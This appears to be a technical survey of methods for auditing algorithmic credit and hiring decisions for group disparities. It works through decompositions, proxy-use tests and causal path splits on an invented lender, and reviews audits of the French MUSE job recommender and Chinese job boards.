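Detailed histories also help predict gender. The standard regression scored 0.137 and CAREER scored about 0.51, on a scale from 0 (no predictive power) to 1 (perfect prediction). As prediction improves, fewer men and women have comparable histories. Vafa and colleagues excluded anyone whose estimated probability of being a woman was below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

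Their method also addresses only the information lost through compression. The full history has no omitted-variable bias by definition, because the target is the wage gap between men and women with the same history. Anything missing from the history, such as job performance, can still account for part of that gap.

### When access to the model solves the problem

An auditor who has the decision rule and every input does not need these bounds to decompose the gap in the model's own decisions. The inputs determine each applicant's approval probability, so no other variable can improve the prediction. $C_Y$ and the bias are therefore both zero, however much the groups differ on variables the model does not use.

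Predicting what would happen if applicants' lives changed is harder, but access to the rule still limits the error. In the previous section, giving B's applicants A's incomes narrowed the gap by 8.0 or 9.2 points, depending on whether the new steady earners moved house. The auditor can also use the formula $0.3 + 0.4z - 0.2w$ to calculate the extremes. The gap would narrow by 11.0 points if none of the new steady earners lived in low-price postcodes, and by 7.0 points if all of them did. As long as nobody else moved, no unmeasured cause could take the answer outside that range.

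Unmeasured causes can matter again when people override the model. Suppose loan officers at the original lender reverse 10 percent of the model's refusals in A and 4 percent in B. Approval rates rise from 54 to 58.6 percent in A and from 38 to 40.5 percent in B, so the gap grows from 16.0 to 18.1 points. The model's 16.0-point gap can still be decomposed exactly. Only the 2.1 points that the officers added could depend on something missing from the log, such as a conversation with the applicant. The auditor should therefore record the model's decision and the final decision separately, and apply a sensitivity analysis only to the overrides.

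Inputs from outside vendors can cause a similar problem. Suppose the lender buys a fraud score from a company that keeps its method secret. If the lender logs the score, the split is still exact, although the auditor cannot tell whether the score reflects payment history or postcode. If the lender doesn't log it, the score is an omitted variable. In that case, if the lender's rule simply adds a multiple of the score, the auditor needs only the average score in each group at each value of the other inputs, which the vendor could supply without revealing its method.

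Even a complete log covers only people who applied. Suppose the lender's website advises people without a steady income who live in low-price postcodes not to apply, and they all follow the advice. This removes 12.3 percent of A and 37.5 percent of B. The lender approves 60.2 percent of the remaining applicants in A and 54.8 percent in B, so the gap appears to have fallen from 16.0 points to 5.4. But if the auditor counts the people who followed the advice as refused, the gap is 18.5 points.

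The New York analysis also used a selected group, since it kept only applications that ended in a loan or a denial. For example, it left out people who withdrew, who may have done so because they expected a refusal. An auditor with access to the lender's systems should ask for records of everyone who started an application, including people the website turned away.

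## Measuring the model's own use of group-correlated features

An auditor who compares applicants on every input of a group-blind model will always find that the inputs explain the whole gap. This doesn't show how much of the gap the lender could remove by using those inputs differently. To measure that, the auditor keeps the same applicants and changes the model.

### Three ways to take out postcode

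The invented lender's original formula, $0.3 + 0.4z - 0.2w$, gives a gap of 16 points. The quickest test is to enter the same postcode value for every applicant and rerun the formula. This leaves a gap of 8.0 points, which comes from income.

A lender that had to give up postcode would probably refit the rest of its formula too. Suppose it fits a new formula to the old scores using income only, with equal numbers of applicants from A and B. Income then gets a weight of 0.474, and the gap is 9.5 points. The lender could instead fit the formula using both income and group, then give everyone the average of the two group terms, because it should not score real applicants by their group. Income then gets a weight of 0.46, and the gap is 9.2 points.

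| Model | Weight on income | Gap (points) | Mean squared change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.400 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Postcode held at its average | 0.400 | 8.0 | 0.0096 |
| Refitted on income and group, group averaged out | 0.460 | 9.2 | 0.0083 |
| Refitted on income alone | 0.474 | 9.5 | 0.0083 |

The weights differ because the weight on income includes part of the effect of any variable that correlates with income and is missing from the model. Steady earners are less likely to live in low-price postcodes, so when postcode is left out, as in the earlier decomposition on income alone, income acts as a proxy for it. This adds 0.06 to the weight on income and 1.2 points to the gap.

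The fit on income alone adds another 0.014 to the weight. A's applicants had scores 6.8 points higher than B's at equal income, and 58 percent of steady earners belong to A, compared with 38 percent of other applicants. A steady income is therefore also a sign of belonging to A, and its role as a stand-in for group adds the last 0.3 points. For the same reason, *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016) warns that leaving race out of a model does not make its predictions race-neutral.

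The gap of 8.0 points is for the model in use, and 9.5 points is the predicted gap if a regulator banned postcode and the lender refitted the model. Income's role as a proxy for group has little effect here because income explains only 4 percent of the variance in group membership, and 4 percent of 6.8 points is 0.3 points. As with the pooled reference group, the effect would be much larger if the lender's other inputs predicted group membership well.

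### Training with group and then averaging it out

The version that averages group out follows Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. They wanted to remove the proxy effects of contentious inputs, such as postcodes and credit scores, while losing less accuracy than if those inputs were banned outright. As Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) describe the method in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, the analyst first fits a model to all the predictors, including the protected attribute, and then makes predictions using only the coefficients of the others. A contentious input stays in the model, but only with the weight it has when the model also includes group.

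If the lender does this with both income and postcode, nothing changes. The old scores depend only on those two inputs, so group gets a weight of zero, postcode keeps its −0.2 and the gap stays at 16 points.

The result is different if the model learned from biased decisions. Suppose loan officers ignored postcode, added 40 points for a steady income and took 20 points off everyone in B. A linear model fitted to those decisions without group would take 7.9 points off for a low-price postcode, and its gap would be 11.4 points. Including group in the fit would reduce the weight on postcode to zero, and once group was averaged out, the gap would be 8.0 points, all from income.

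*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a test based on this comparison. The auditor trains the model with and without group as an input and measures how much each version uses the suspect input. If that use drops when group is available, the suspect input was standing in for group, and if it stays the same, the model uses the input for some other reason. Postcode passes under the lender's original formula, where its weight is −0.2 either way, and fails when the model copies the biased officers.

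This test is good at finding stand-ins for group that arise in training, but it can miss bias in the training data. If officers had marked down low-price postcodes because of who lived there, the weight on postcode would be −0.2 with or without group in the fit. The auditor would wrongly conclude that postcode was not a stand-in for group.

Averaging group out also worsens *calibration*, the match between a model's scores and the actual rates. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018), whose own method masks group after training, acknowledges that no method against proxying keeps a model calibrated. The old scores of steady earners averaged 0.650, but the averaged-out model gives them 0.644. It gives other applicants 0.184, up from an average of 0.176. The loss of calibration is small here because income predicts group only weakly.

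### Flexibility or triangulation

A more flexible model can change the gap even if the inputs stay the same. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression with a random forest, neither of which used race as an input, in predicting defaults on close to 10 million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, the forest predicted a lower risk than logistic regression did for about 65 percent of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

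They considered two explanations. Under *flexibility*, the forest finds real patterns in default that the logit misses, and these patterns count against some groups more than others. Under *triangulation*, combinations of permitted inputs reveal race, so the forest can reproduce racial differences in default without having race as an input.

An example with one input shows how alike these can look. Borrowers have a low, middle or high value of the input. Eighty percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have the middle value, and the rest of each group is split equally between low and high. In both cases below, 3.2 percent of A and 5.6 percent of B default, and a straight-line model predicts a 4.4 percent chance of default for everyone.

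| | Flexibility | Triangulation |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 2% in the middle, 8% at the ends | 3.2% in A, 5.6% in B |
| Flexible model's prediction | 2% in the middle, 8% at the ends | 4% in the middle, 5% at the ends |
| Gap in its predictions | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Group's share of the accuracy gain if added first | 17% | 100% |
| Group's share if added last | 0% | 83% |

In the triangulation case, the flexible model predicts more defaults at the ends only because three quarters of the people there belong to B.

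The last two rows show the test that Fuster and colleagues used. They added race to the logit, then switched to a forest that also read race, and divided the total gain in accuracy between the two steps. They also did it in the opposite order. Their September 2020 slides give these results for race's share of the gain:

| Accuracy measure | Race added first | Race added last |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 5.9% | 8.8% |
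| Precision | 7.9% | 22.8% |
| R² | 2.0% | 12.3% |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, and precision measures how many predicted defaults are real. By R², the logit accounted for 2.80 percent of the variation in default without race and 2.81 percent with it, while the forest with race accounted for 3.29 percent. When race could also interact with the other inputs before the switch to the forest, its share of the improvement rose to about 8 percent on two of the measures and 31 percent on precision. Fuster and colleagues were still presenting the 2 to 8 percent figures in February 2023.

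All these percentages are shares of an improvement in accuracy, which can differ greatly from shares of the racial gap. Suppose that in the triangulation case, one in five borrowers in each group also has a combination of inputs that adds 9 points to the risk of default, and that only the flexible model detects it. If group is added first, it now accounts for only 10 percent of the gain in R². But the extra pattern is equally common in A and B, so triangulation still produces the entire gap in predictions.

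The published paper attributes the growth in disparities "primarily to greater flexibility". The accuracy figures make this plausible, but an auditor can measure how much of a gap comes from triangulation by training the flexible model with group as an input, averaging group out of its predictions and seeing how far the gap falls. The data contained about fifteen standard mortgage fields, which limited how well any model could identify race, so a lender with shopping or location data might find more triangulation.

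Fuster and colleagues also estimated what would happen if competing lenders set interest rates using each model. Switching to the forest would raise acceptance rates from 77.7 to 79.3 percent for Black applicants and from 90.3 to 91.1 percent for White non-Hispanic applicants, narrowing the gap between them. But the gap in their average interest rates would grow from about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. This is another reason to define the gap before testing the model.

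### Correlation with group and influence on decisions

Some audits test only whether the inputs reveal a person's group. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) used the records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan to train models to predict default, and others to predict gender from the remaining inputs. The gender models had an area under the curve of up to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the personal characteristics, age was the best predictor of gender.

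They conclude that the credit models learn to discriminate through proxies, but a score of 0.65 describes the data, not the models' decisions. For the invented lender, income and postcode predict group with an area under the curve of 0.72, and would do so even if the lender approved everyone. The credit models in the study gave men and women similar outcomes on all three standard measures, so the information about gender in the inputs had little effect on the average decision.

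Navya and colleagues also compared how much each input contributed to predictions for men and for women, which does involve the models. The contribution of age differed most, with a t-statistic of about −7. But t-statistics grow with sample size, so among thousands of card holders even a trivial difference can produce a large t-statistic. The size of the difference in predicted risk would be more informative.

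Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define *proxy use* so that it requires both correlation and influence. They look at components of a linear model. A component is any sum of the model's terms in which each term is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. For the lender, this means $P = 0.4\,a_1 z - 0.2\,a_2 w$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are those numbers. With $G$ equal to 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, they measure

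$$\text{association} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,G)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}, \qquad \text{influence} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

Association is the squared correlation between the component and group membership. Influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the whole score. The model has proxy use if at least one component reaches a chosen threshold for both measures.

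| Component of the lender's formula | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Income term | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Postcode term | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Whole score | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Postcode term plus a quarter of the income term | 0.16 | 0.25 |

With thresholds of 0.15 for association and 0.20 for influence, the combination in the last row is a proxy, but the individual inputs and the whole score are not. To catch such combinations, Yeom and colleagues allow fractions of terms. They provide an exact search, which can be slow, and a faster one that may raise false alarms but never misses a proxy.

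It is hard to know what a lender should do about a quarter of its income term, and the result depends on thresholds the auditor picks. With an influence threshold of 0.35, the auditor would find no proxy in this lender's model. The two measures are more useful for ranking components than for passing or failing a model.

The definition can apply even when the gap is zero. Suppose the lender keeps its formula but adds 32 points to the scores of half of B's applicants, chosen at random. The groups' average scores are now equal, but the other half of B still receives the full postcode penalty, and the postcode term in the original formula is as strongly associated with group as before. Yeom and colleagues give a similar example from predictive policing, and note that the US Supreme Court does not accept equal overall outcomes as a complete defence to a disparate-impact claim.

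For yes-or-no decisions, an earlier measure of influence is the probability that a decision changes when the auditor replaces a component with that of a randomly chosen person. Replacing the postcode entries in this way changes 27 percent of the lender's decisions when the cut-off is 0.6, but none when it is 0.5, because the lender then approves all steady earners and nobody else. Postcode is equally correlated with group in both cases, but the lender's decisions use it as a proxy only at the 0.6 cut-off. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) argues that measuring unequal outcomes is not enough because it doesn't establish their cause, which matters for legal arguments and for choosing a repair.

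### Dividing the gap among the inputs

The linear decomposition attributes 8.0 points of the lender's gap to income and 8.0 to postcode. Each contribution depends on both the weight the model gives the input and how strongly the input correlates with group. An input contributes nothing if its weight is zero or if its average is the same in both groups.

The split by Tierny and colleagues, in squared units, uses the same two ingredients. Its four terms are:

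$$\underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\beta\cdot\mu_G\big)}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(G,\ \beta\cdot\mu_G\big)}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_G)}_{\text{structural}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on group, $\beta$ the weights on the other inputs, $\mu_G$ the average inputs in each group and $\sigma_G$ the standard deviation of scores in each group. A group-blind model has a $\gamma$ of zero, so only the indirect and structural terms remain. For the lender, the indirect term is 0.0064 and the structural term is only 0.0001, because the spread of scores is almost the same in A and B.

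Squaring makes the effect of a repair look larger. For example, holding postcode constant halves the gap but cuts the indirect term, which is squared, by three quarters, from 0.0064 to 0.0016. A report should therefore also give the gap in points.

Tierny and colleagues also derive the most accurate linear model that removes all four terms. It standardises scores within each group and then moves both groups to a common average and spread. Under this correction, a steady earner outside the low-price postcodes would score 0.63 as a member of A and 0.76 as a member of B. The corrected model needs each applicant's group as an input, so a lender barred from using race in its decisions could use the split for diagnosis but could not adopt the correction.

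When a model is not linear, an auditor can use Shapley values instead. These assign each input a share of the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. If the auditor averages each input's Shapley values within each group and subtracts B's average from A's, the results add up to the gap. For the lender's original formula, this again gives 8.0 points for income and 8.0 for postcode.

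Two common ways to calculate Shapley values differ in how they fill in an input that the auditor has temporarily removed. One uses values from random applicants, while the other uses values only from applicants who resemble this one on the remaining inputs. Suppose the lender dropped postcode and used the formula $0.3 + 0.4z$, with a gap of 8.0 points. The first method attributes all 8.0 points to income. The second attributes 5.0 to income and 3.0 to postcode, even though the model no longer uses postcode, because an applicant's postcode helps predict income and therefore the score.

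With the first method, an input can therefore contribute to the gap only if it influences the score, while with the second, correlation alone can be enough. An audit of the model's own use of postcode needs the first method. Its drawback is that it sometimes combines input values that no real applicant would have together, and a complex model may behave oddly on those combinations.

### Testing a scorecard and neutralising one variable

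Hurlin and colleagues designed their diagnostics for validation teams in banks and supervisory authorities, which generally have to take a finished credit model as given. They first test statistically whether the model treats the groups equally under a definition of fairness that the auditor chooses, such as equal approval rates overall or equal rates among people with similar income, job tenure, marital status and credit history. If the test rejects equality, they look for the variables responsible by giving every applicant the same value of one variable at a time. If this restores equality, the variable is a candidate for repair, and the lender can fix it at a common value without retraining the model.

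On a database of retail borrowers, the tests rejected fairness when a model used gender as an input. Without gender, most models passed on every measure, but some highly nonlinear ones still failed. The results also depended strongly on hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, so two lenders with the same data and the same kind of model could get different test results.

Hurlin and colleagues found that some candidate variables correlated strongly with gender, default or both, while others correlated only weakly with either. An auditor who screened inputs by their correlation with gender would have missed the weakly correlated ones. The diagnostic can detect an input that matters only in combination with others, because it measures influence on the gap in decisions. In some models, neutralising a single variable was enough to pass the tests while preserving overall predictive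 performance.

Passing a test does not prove that a model is fair. If the invented lender used a lottery to turn its scores into approvals and had only 50 applicants from each group, a gap of 16 points would not be statistically significant. The test result should be reported with the size of the gap and its confidence interval.

The choice of common value also matters when the lender uses a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender's gap is 34.8 points. If the auditor gives everyone a postcode outside the low-price areas, the lender approves all steady earners and the gap is 20 points. If everyone gets a low-price postcode instead, no score reaches 0.6, so the lender approves nobody and the gap is zero. To guard against repairs like this, Hurlin and colleagues compare the repaired models on both fairness and performance and discard any that another beats on both.

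### Splitting a predictor's gap by causal path

The tests so far treat postcode as a column in a file. Plecko and Bareinboim also ask how group came to be related to each input. They divide the gap in a predictor's decisions into a direct effect of group, an indirect effect through its consequences, and a spurious part, which arises when group and an input share a cause. They then divide each of these into a part from the score and a part from rounding the score to a decision:

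$$\Delta = \text{direct}_{s} + \text{direct}_{r} + \text{indirect}_{s} + \text{indirect}_{r} + \text{spurious}_{s} + \text{spurious}_{r},$$

where $s$ stands for the score and $r$ for rounding. Signs are arranged here so that the parts add up.

For the lender's scores, the direct effect is zero because the formula doesn't use group. If group causes both income and postcode, the indirect effect is the full 16 points. But Plecko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a variable that group does not cause. If that holds here, the spurious part is 14.3 points and the indirect effect is 1.7. The 14.3 points are the explained part of an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with postcode as the covariate and A as the reference group. The two versions have the same model and applicants and differ only in the auditor's causal diagram.

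Splitting a gap by path can show a change that doesn't appear in the total. Suppose a firm scores applicants at 0.1, plus 0.05 for men and 0.5 for a PhD, and that 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women have a PhD. The gap in average scores is 10 points, with 5 coming directly from gender and 5 through the PhD. If the firm then hires only applicants who score above 0.5, it hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else. The hiring gap is also 10 points, but the direct effect is now zero and all 10 points come through the PhD.

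This is an instance of an example by Plecko and Bareinboim, whose formula would put the hiring gap at 20 points. Their formula is right only if the qualification varies continuously, but in their example it is a degree that people either have or lack. The general method doesn't depend on this, but the example shows that rounding need not amplify every part of a gap, although they suggest it would here.

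They also prove that, if their causal diagram is correct, group has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects on the most accurate possible score as on the true outcome. An auditor can therefore check a model by comparing these effects. If group has a direct effect on the score but not on repayment, the lender's model introduced that effect. The Florida reoffending scores failed this comparison.

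Plecko and Bareinboim call the business-necessity defence *weak* if it covers only the disparity already present in the outcome, and *strong* if it also covers the disparity that rounding adds. If the PhD is a genuine requirement and the scores are accurate, the weak version allows 5 points of the 10-point hiring gap and the strong version allows all 10. The weak version would be hard for many firms to meet, because almost any cut-off changes the size of a gap.

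In another example, Plecko and Bareinboim study a system that selects the half of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital with the highest predicted need for close monitoring. The direct effect made selection less likely for African American patients than for white patients, while the indirect and spurious effects made it more likely. Opposing effects like these could offset each other and leave only a small total gap. The decomposition separates influence along the direct and indirect paths from spurious correlation, but an auditor can rely on it only if they can defend the causal diagram.

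### When the proxy also predicts the outcome

A lender may object that postcode predicts repayment. If it does, postcode has a legitimate use even though it is correlated with group and influences decisions, and none of the tests above shows that the lender should drop it.

The comparison from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* helps when an input predicts the outcome only because it reveals a protected trait. In an example the paper quotes, an insurer learns which applicants belong to a particular Facebook group. Membership predicts claims, but probably would not if the model also included applicants' genetic predisposition to cancer. There is a better case for keeping an input that still predicts the outcome after the auditor adds the protected trait to the model.

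Hurlin and colleagues describe a stricter test by Bartlett and others, the *input accountability test*. It relates each input to the outcome separately and checks whether the part of the input that the outcome doesn't explain still correlates with group. If it does, the lender has to exclude the input. Suppose the invented lender's formula gives each applicant's true chance of repaying. With enough data, both income and postcode would still fail, because neither fully explains the difference in repayment between A and B, and repayment doesn't fully explain how either input differs between the groups. A test that excludes steady income is too strict, and this one becomes stricter as the lender collects more data.

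A more practical approach is to measure how much each input contributes to accuracy and to the gap. Under the same assumption, the auditor can drop one input at a time, refit the model and compare the losses.

| Input dropped | Predictive gain lost | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 13% | 41% |
| Income | 53% | 13% |

The predictive gain is the reduction in squared error compared with giving everyone the same score. Income is clearly worth keeping. Postcode contributes to accuracy, but it contributes three times as much to the gap, and the lender should have to show that no other feature could replace it. Payment history, for instance, might provide the same information about risk while differing less between the groups.

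Yeom and colleagues let the auditor mark a justified input as exempt, and their search then ignores proxies based on it. They tested the method on two law-enforcement datasets. In one of them, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker than the strongest one found without the exemption. The exempt input had accounted for most of the proxy use, so whether that use was acceptable depended mainly on whether police were justified in using the variable.

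*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) separates *proxies*, which should have no influence on the prediction, from *resolving variables*, through which group is allowed to affect it. Resolving variables resemble the allowable covariates of a decomposition. Ignoring a proxy may not remove its influence, because it can also affect other inputs. Suppose living in a low-price postcode lowers someone's chance of finding steady work by 35 points. A lender that ignored postcode would still penalise it through income, by 0.4 × 35 = 14 points. To cancel this, the lender would have to add 14 points for a low-price postcode, which would reduce the gap to 2.4 points.

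Few lenders would accept that correction, and a lender that predicts repayment accurately would have good reason to refuse it. People without steady work are less likely to repay, whatever the reason they lack it. The bonus would also go to steady earners in low-price postcodes who had lost nothing. The correction makes more sense for a scholarship or a training place, where the aim may be to find people whose circumstances have held them back.

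Evidence that an input predicts repayment is also limited by the repayment records, which leave out applicants the lender refused. If the lender has long refused most applicants from low-price postcodes, the few it approved were probably unusually likely to repay, and the records may make those postcodes look safer than they are. Missing information can also make the postcodes look riskier than they are, for example if borrowers there default because they are charged higher rates and the records omit those rates.

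## Audits of job recommendation and hiring systems

The job recommender that Bied and colleagues audited for the French employment service describes each job seeker with 483 numbers, none of which is gender. It ranks job ads instead of approving or refusing people, so the audit had to cover several outcomes. For the top ad on each person's list, the audit recorded the pay, distance from home, contract type, hours and occupation.

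### The set-up of the French audit

The data cover one region, Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, from 2019 to mid-2022, with 1.2 million job seekers, 2.2 million ads and 285,992 hires. The recommender, MUSE, was trained on the hires to match people with jobs. Its first stage picks 1,000 ads for each person and its second stage ranks them. The employment service was not using MUSE to issue recommendations when the audit was published.

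The table lists the search criteria and qualifications that served as covariates, and the other inputs.

| Covariates | Other inputs |
|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable wage, hours, type of contract | Number of children |
| Desired sector and occupation | CV text and its length |
| Longest acceptable commute, means of transport | Past spells of unemployment, reason for registering |
| Experience, training, skills, languages, driving licences | Obstacles to finding work, type of support received |
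| District (*département*) | Exact location, local unemployment, density of firms |

If women have more children than men with the same search criteria, any effect of children on the recommendations counts as unexplained. The longest commute a person will accept counts as an explanation, although a woman may set a short limit because of childcare. Both choices are defensible for a service meant to find people the jobs they ask for.

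The main analysis started with all 358,682 people registered in one week of April 2022. The overlap restriction kept only people whose estimated probability of being a woman was between 5 and 95 percent. This removed 38 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women, leaving 234,145 people.

They then estimated the gap at equal covariates, $\tau$, from

$$Y - m(Z) = \tau\,\big[G - p(Z)\big] + \varepsilon,$$

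where $Y$ is the outcome, $G$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, $m(Z)$ is the average outcome among people with covariates $Z$, $p(Z)$ is the share of them who are women, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Random forests supplied $m$ and $p$. This is a flexible, doubly robust version of the pooled regression with a group indicator.

The paper presents $\tau$ as the unexplained part with men as the reference group, which is exact only if the gap is the same at every $Z$. Otherwise, $\tau$ gives the most weight to profiles that are about equally common among men and women.

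### The gaps before and after conditioning

The table gives women's average minus men's. An occupation is male-dominated if fewer than 20 percent of its job seekers are women. Fit is the match with the person's own criteria, from 0 to 1.

| Top recommended job | Everyone | Overlap sample | Overlap sample, equal covariates | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log wage | −0.023 | −0.016 | −0.004 | 25% |
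| Distance (km) | −0.474 | −0.231 | +0.400 | sign reversed |
| Permanent contract (points) | −4.0 | −3.4 | −1.4 | 41% |
| Male-dominated occupation (points) | −41.1 | −21.9 | −3.3 | 15% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 19% |
| Fit with search criteria | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 | 58% |

The paper reports that 17 percent of the wage gap is unexplained, which matches 0.004 divided by 0.023. But 0.023 is the total gap for everyone, while 0.004 is the unexplained gap in the overlap sample only. The total gap in that sample is 0.016, so the unexplained share is 25 percent. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2023) gave the same figure in their slides on this audit, *Équité dans les recommandations d'emploi*. The drop from 0.023 to 0.016 came from removing people outside the overlap sample, so it belongs to neither the explained nor the unexplained part of the decomposition.

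MUSE recommended jobs slightly closer to home for women than for men. Differences in search criteria and qualifications alone would have made women's recommended jobs 0.63 km closer than men's, which is more than the actual gap. Among people with the same search criteria and qualifications, women's recommended jobs were 0.4 km farther away than men's.

The gap in fit is the hardest to defend because the covariates are meant to help give people what they ask for. The index averages five yes-or-no checks, so a gap of 0.011 means about one more unmet criterion for every 18 women.

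When Bied and colleagues repeated the estimates with two other fitting methods, the signs stayed the same but the sizes changed, although they describe the results as robust. The unexplained wage gap is 0.006 with a lasso (a linear regression that shrinks small coefficients) and 0.010 with boosted trees, which would be 38 and 63 percent of the overlap gap. With boosted trees, the gap in male-dominated occupations is 11 points instead of 3.3.

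*Toward Job Recommendation for All*, a companion paper by Bied, Nathan and colleagues on the same recommender, used data up to September 2022 and slightly different covariates. Conditioning hardly reduced the log wage gap, from 0.007 to 0.006, and the gap in distance was no longer significant at equal covariates. The percentage of the wage gap "explained" varies too much between analyses to quote alone, so the safest summary is that MUSE recommended jobs paying between 0.4 and 1 percent less to women than to men with similar criteria.

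The two papers also interpret the estimate differently. The companion paper treats it as the effect of gender on recommendations, which requires assuming that gender is unrelated to a person's potential recommendations given the covariates. The workshop paper's interpretation is safer because it accepts, as Flachaire and Picard do, that group membership is not a treatment.

### Recommendations, hires and applications

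A recommender trained on past hires could copy or widen the gender gaps in them. To find out, Bied and colleagues estimated the same gaps for the jobs people got and the jobs they applied for. The comparison with hires covers 25,783 people in the overlap sample, and the comparison with applications covers 12,515 of them. All gaps are women minus men at equal covariates.

| Outcome | Hires | MUSE, same people | Applications | MUSE, same people |
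|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log wage | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| Distance (km) | −1.7 | +0.5 | −4.3 | +0.5 |
| Permanent contract (points) | −3.4 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Male-dominated occupation (points) | −14.1 | −5.8 | −14.2 | −6.7 |
| Weekly hours | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Fit with search criteria | −0.019 | −0.022 | −0.029 | −0.025 |

There is no sign that MUSE amplified the gaps in its training data. It significantly narrowed the gaps in occupation and hours, and roughly reproduced those in contracts and fit. The wage gap was half as large in the recommendations as in the hires, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

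According to the paper's discussion of applications, MUSE differed only in occupation and hours, but the results also show a significant difference in distance. Women applied for jobs 4.3 km closer to home than men with the same criteria did, while MUSE recommended jobs to women that were half a kilometre farther from home than those it recommended to these men. The smaller gap in recommendations is not an improvement if women want a short commute more than their stated limit shows.

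Bied and colleagues compared recommendations with applications to separate job seekers' preferences from recruiters' biases. Hires reflect both, while applications come before the recruiter's choice. Much larger gaps in recommendations than in applications would therefore suggest that MUSE had learned from biased recruiters, but they did not find such gaps.

Applications do not purely reflect preferences either, as the paper's own model shows. A person applies if

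$$\tilde\pi\,(U - U_0) \ge k,$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the chance of being hired that the person expects, $U$ the value of the job, $U_0$ the value of going without it and $k$ the cost of applying. If a job is worth 100 more than going without and an application costs 10, anyone who expects at least a 10 percent chance will apply. A woman who wants the job but expects recruiters to reject her 95 times in 100 will not. A recommender that matches past applications can then steer other women away from such jobs, without adding any bias of its own.

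### Retraining against an adversary

Bied and colleagues next tried to remove information about gender from the second stage of MUSE. They trained another network, the adversary, to guess a person's gender from MUSE's internal representation of the person and the ad. MUSE then minimised

$$L_{\text{hires}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{adversary}},$$

so that it gained when it predicted hires well and when the adversary guessed badly. The penalty $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

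The performance measure is recall, the share of hired people whose actual job was among MUSE's top 20 recommendations. The table shows recall and some of the gaps at equal covariates, among hired people.

| | No penalty | λ = 0.001 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's accuracy | not given | 85% | 53% |
| Recall, everyone | 35.1% | 34.6% | 33.5% |
| Recall, women | 36.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Recall, men | 33.3% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
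| Log wage gap | −0.005 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Permanent contract (points) | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Male-dominated occupation (points) | −5.8 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Weekly hours | −0.70 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Fit with search criteria | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.003 |

With the heaviest penalty, the adversary did little better than chance. The wage gap was no longer significant, but smaller gaps remained in contracts, occupation, hours, distance and fit. Recall fell by 1.6 points overall, and by more for women than for men.

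Almost all of the narrowing came with the lightest penalty, when the adversary still guessed gender correctly 85 percent of the time. As in the tests for proxy use, a model can contain information about gender that has little influence on its output. But the drop is a little suspicious, because the gaps hardly changed as the penalty then rose a thousandfold. The comparison needs a control model, retrained in the same way with a penalty of zero, to show whether the penalty caused the drop.

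This method removes gender differences whether or not they come from search criteria. Before retraining, the jobs recommended to women had 1.9 fewer hours a week than those recommended to men, and the covariates accounted for 1.2 of those hours. After retraining, the total difference was 0.3 hours, so MUSE may have given less weight to requests for shorter hours. The results include the gap in fit between women and men but not the average fit, which would show whether it did. Bied and colleagues left for later work a version that targets only the gap at equal covariates.

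Recall is also a biased measure of such a repair. It scores a recommender on how well it predicts past hires, so a model that stops copying a gendered pattern in those hires scores lower even if job seekers are better off. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) have since built a measure of job seekers' welfare from a model of job search and field experiments, which would be a better test. Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, the website of the collaboration behind MUSE, still lists the 2023 audit as its main work on fairness and mentions plans for randomised experiments on fairness adjustments.

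### Identical profiles on Chinese job boards

Outsiders can audit a job board by creating fictitious users, though they cannot decompose its recommendations without its user data. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) set up 2,240 fictitious profiles on China's four largest job boards between 2020 and 2021. The profiles in each pair had the same education, experience, current job, pay, city and desired occupation, and differed only in declared gender, which the boards require, and a first name to match.

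Zhang and Kuhn put both profiles in each pair online at the same moment and recorded the jobs the board recommended. Over the next six weeks, they logged in to each profile three more times and applied for the top ten jobs on its list. They collected 177,320 recommendations in total.

Of the jobs that a board recommended to one profile, 87.6% also went to its twin. The table gives the men's average minus the women's, first for jobs that only one twin saw and then for all jobs.

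| Job characteristic | Seen by one twin only | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | +1.5% | +0.2% |
| Experience requested | +7.2% | +0.9% |
| Stereotypically female wording (standard deviations) | −0.58 | −0.07 |
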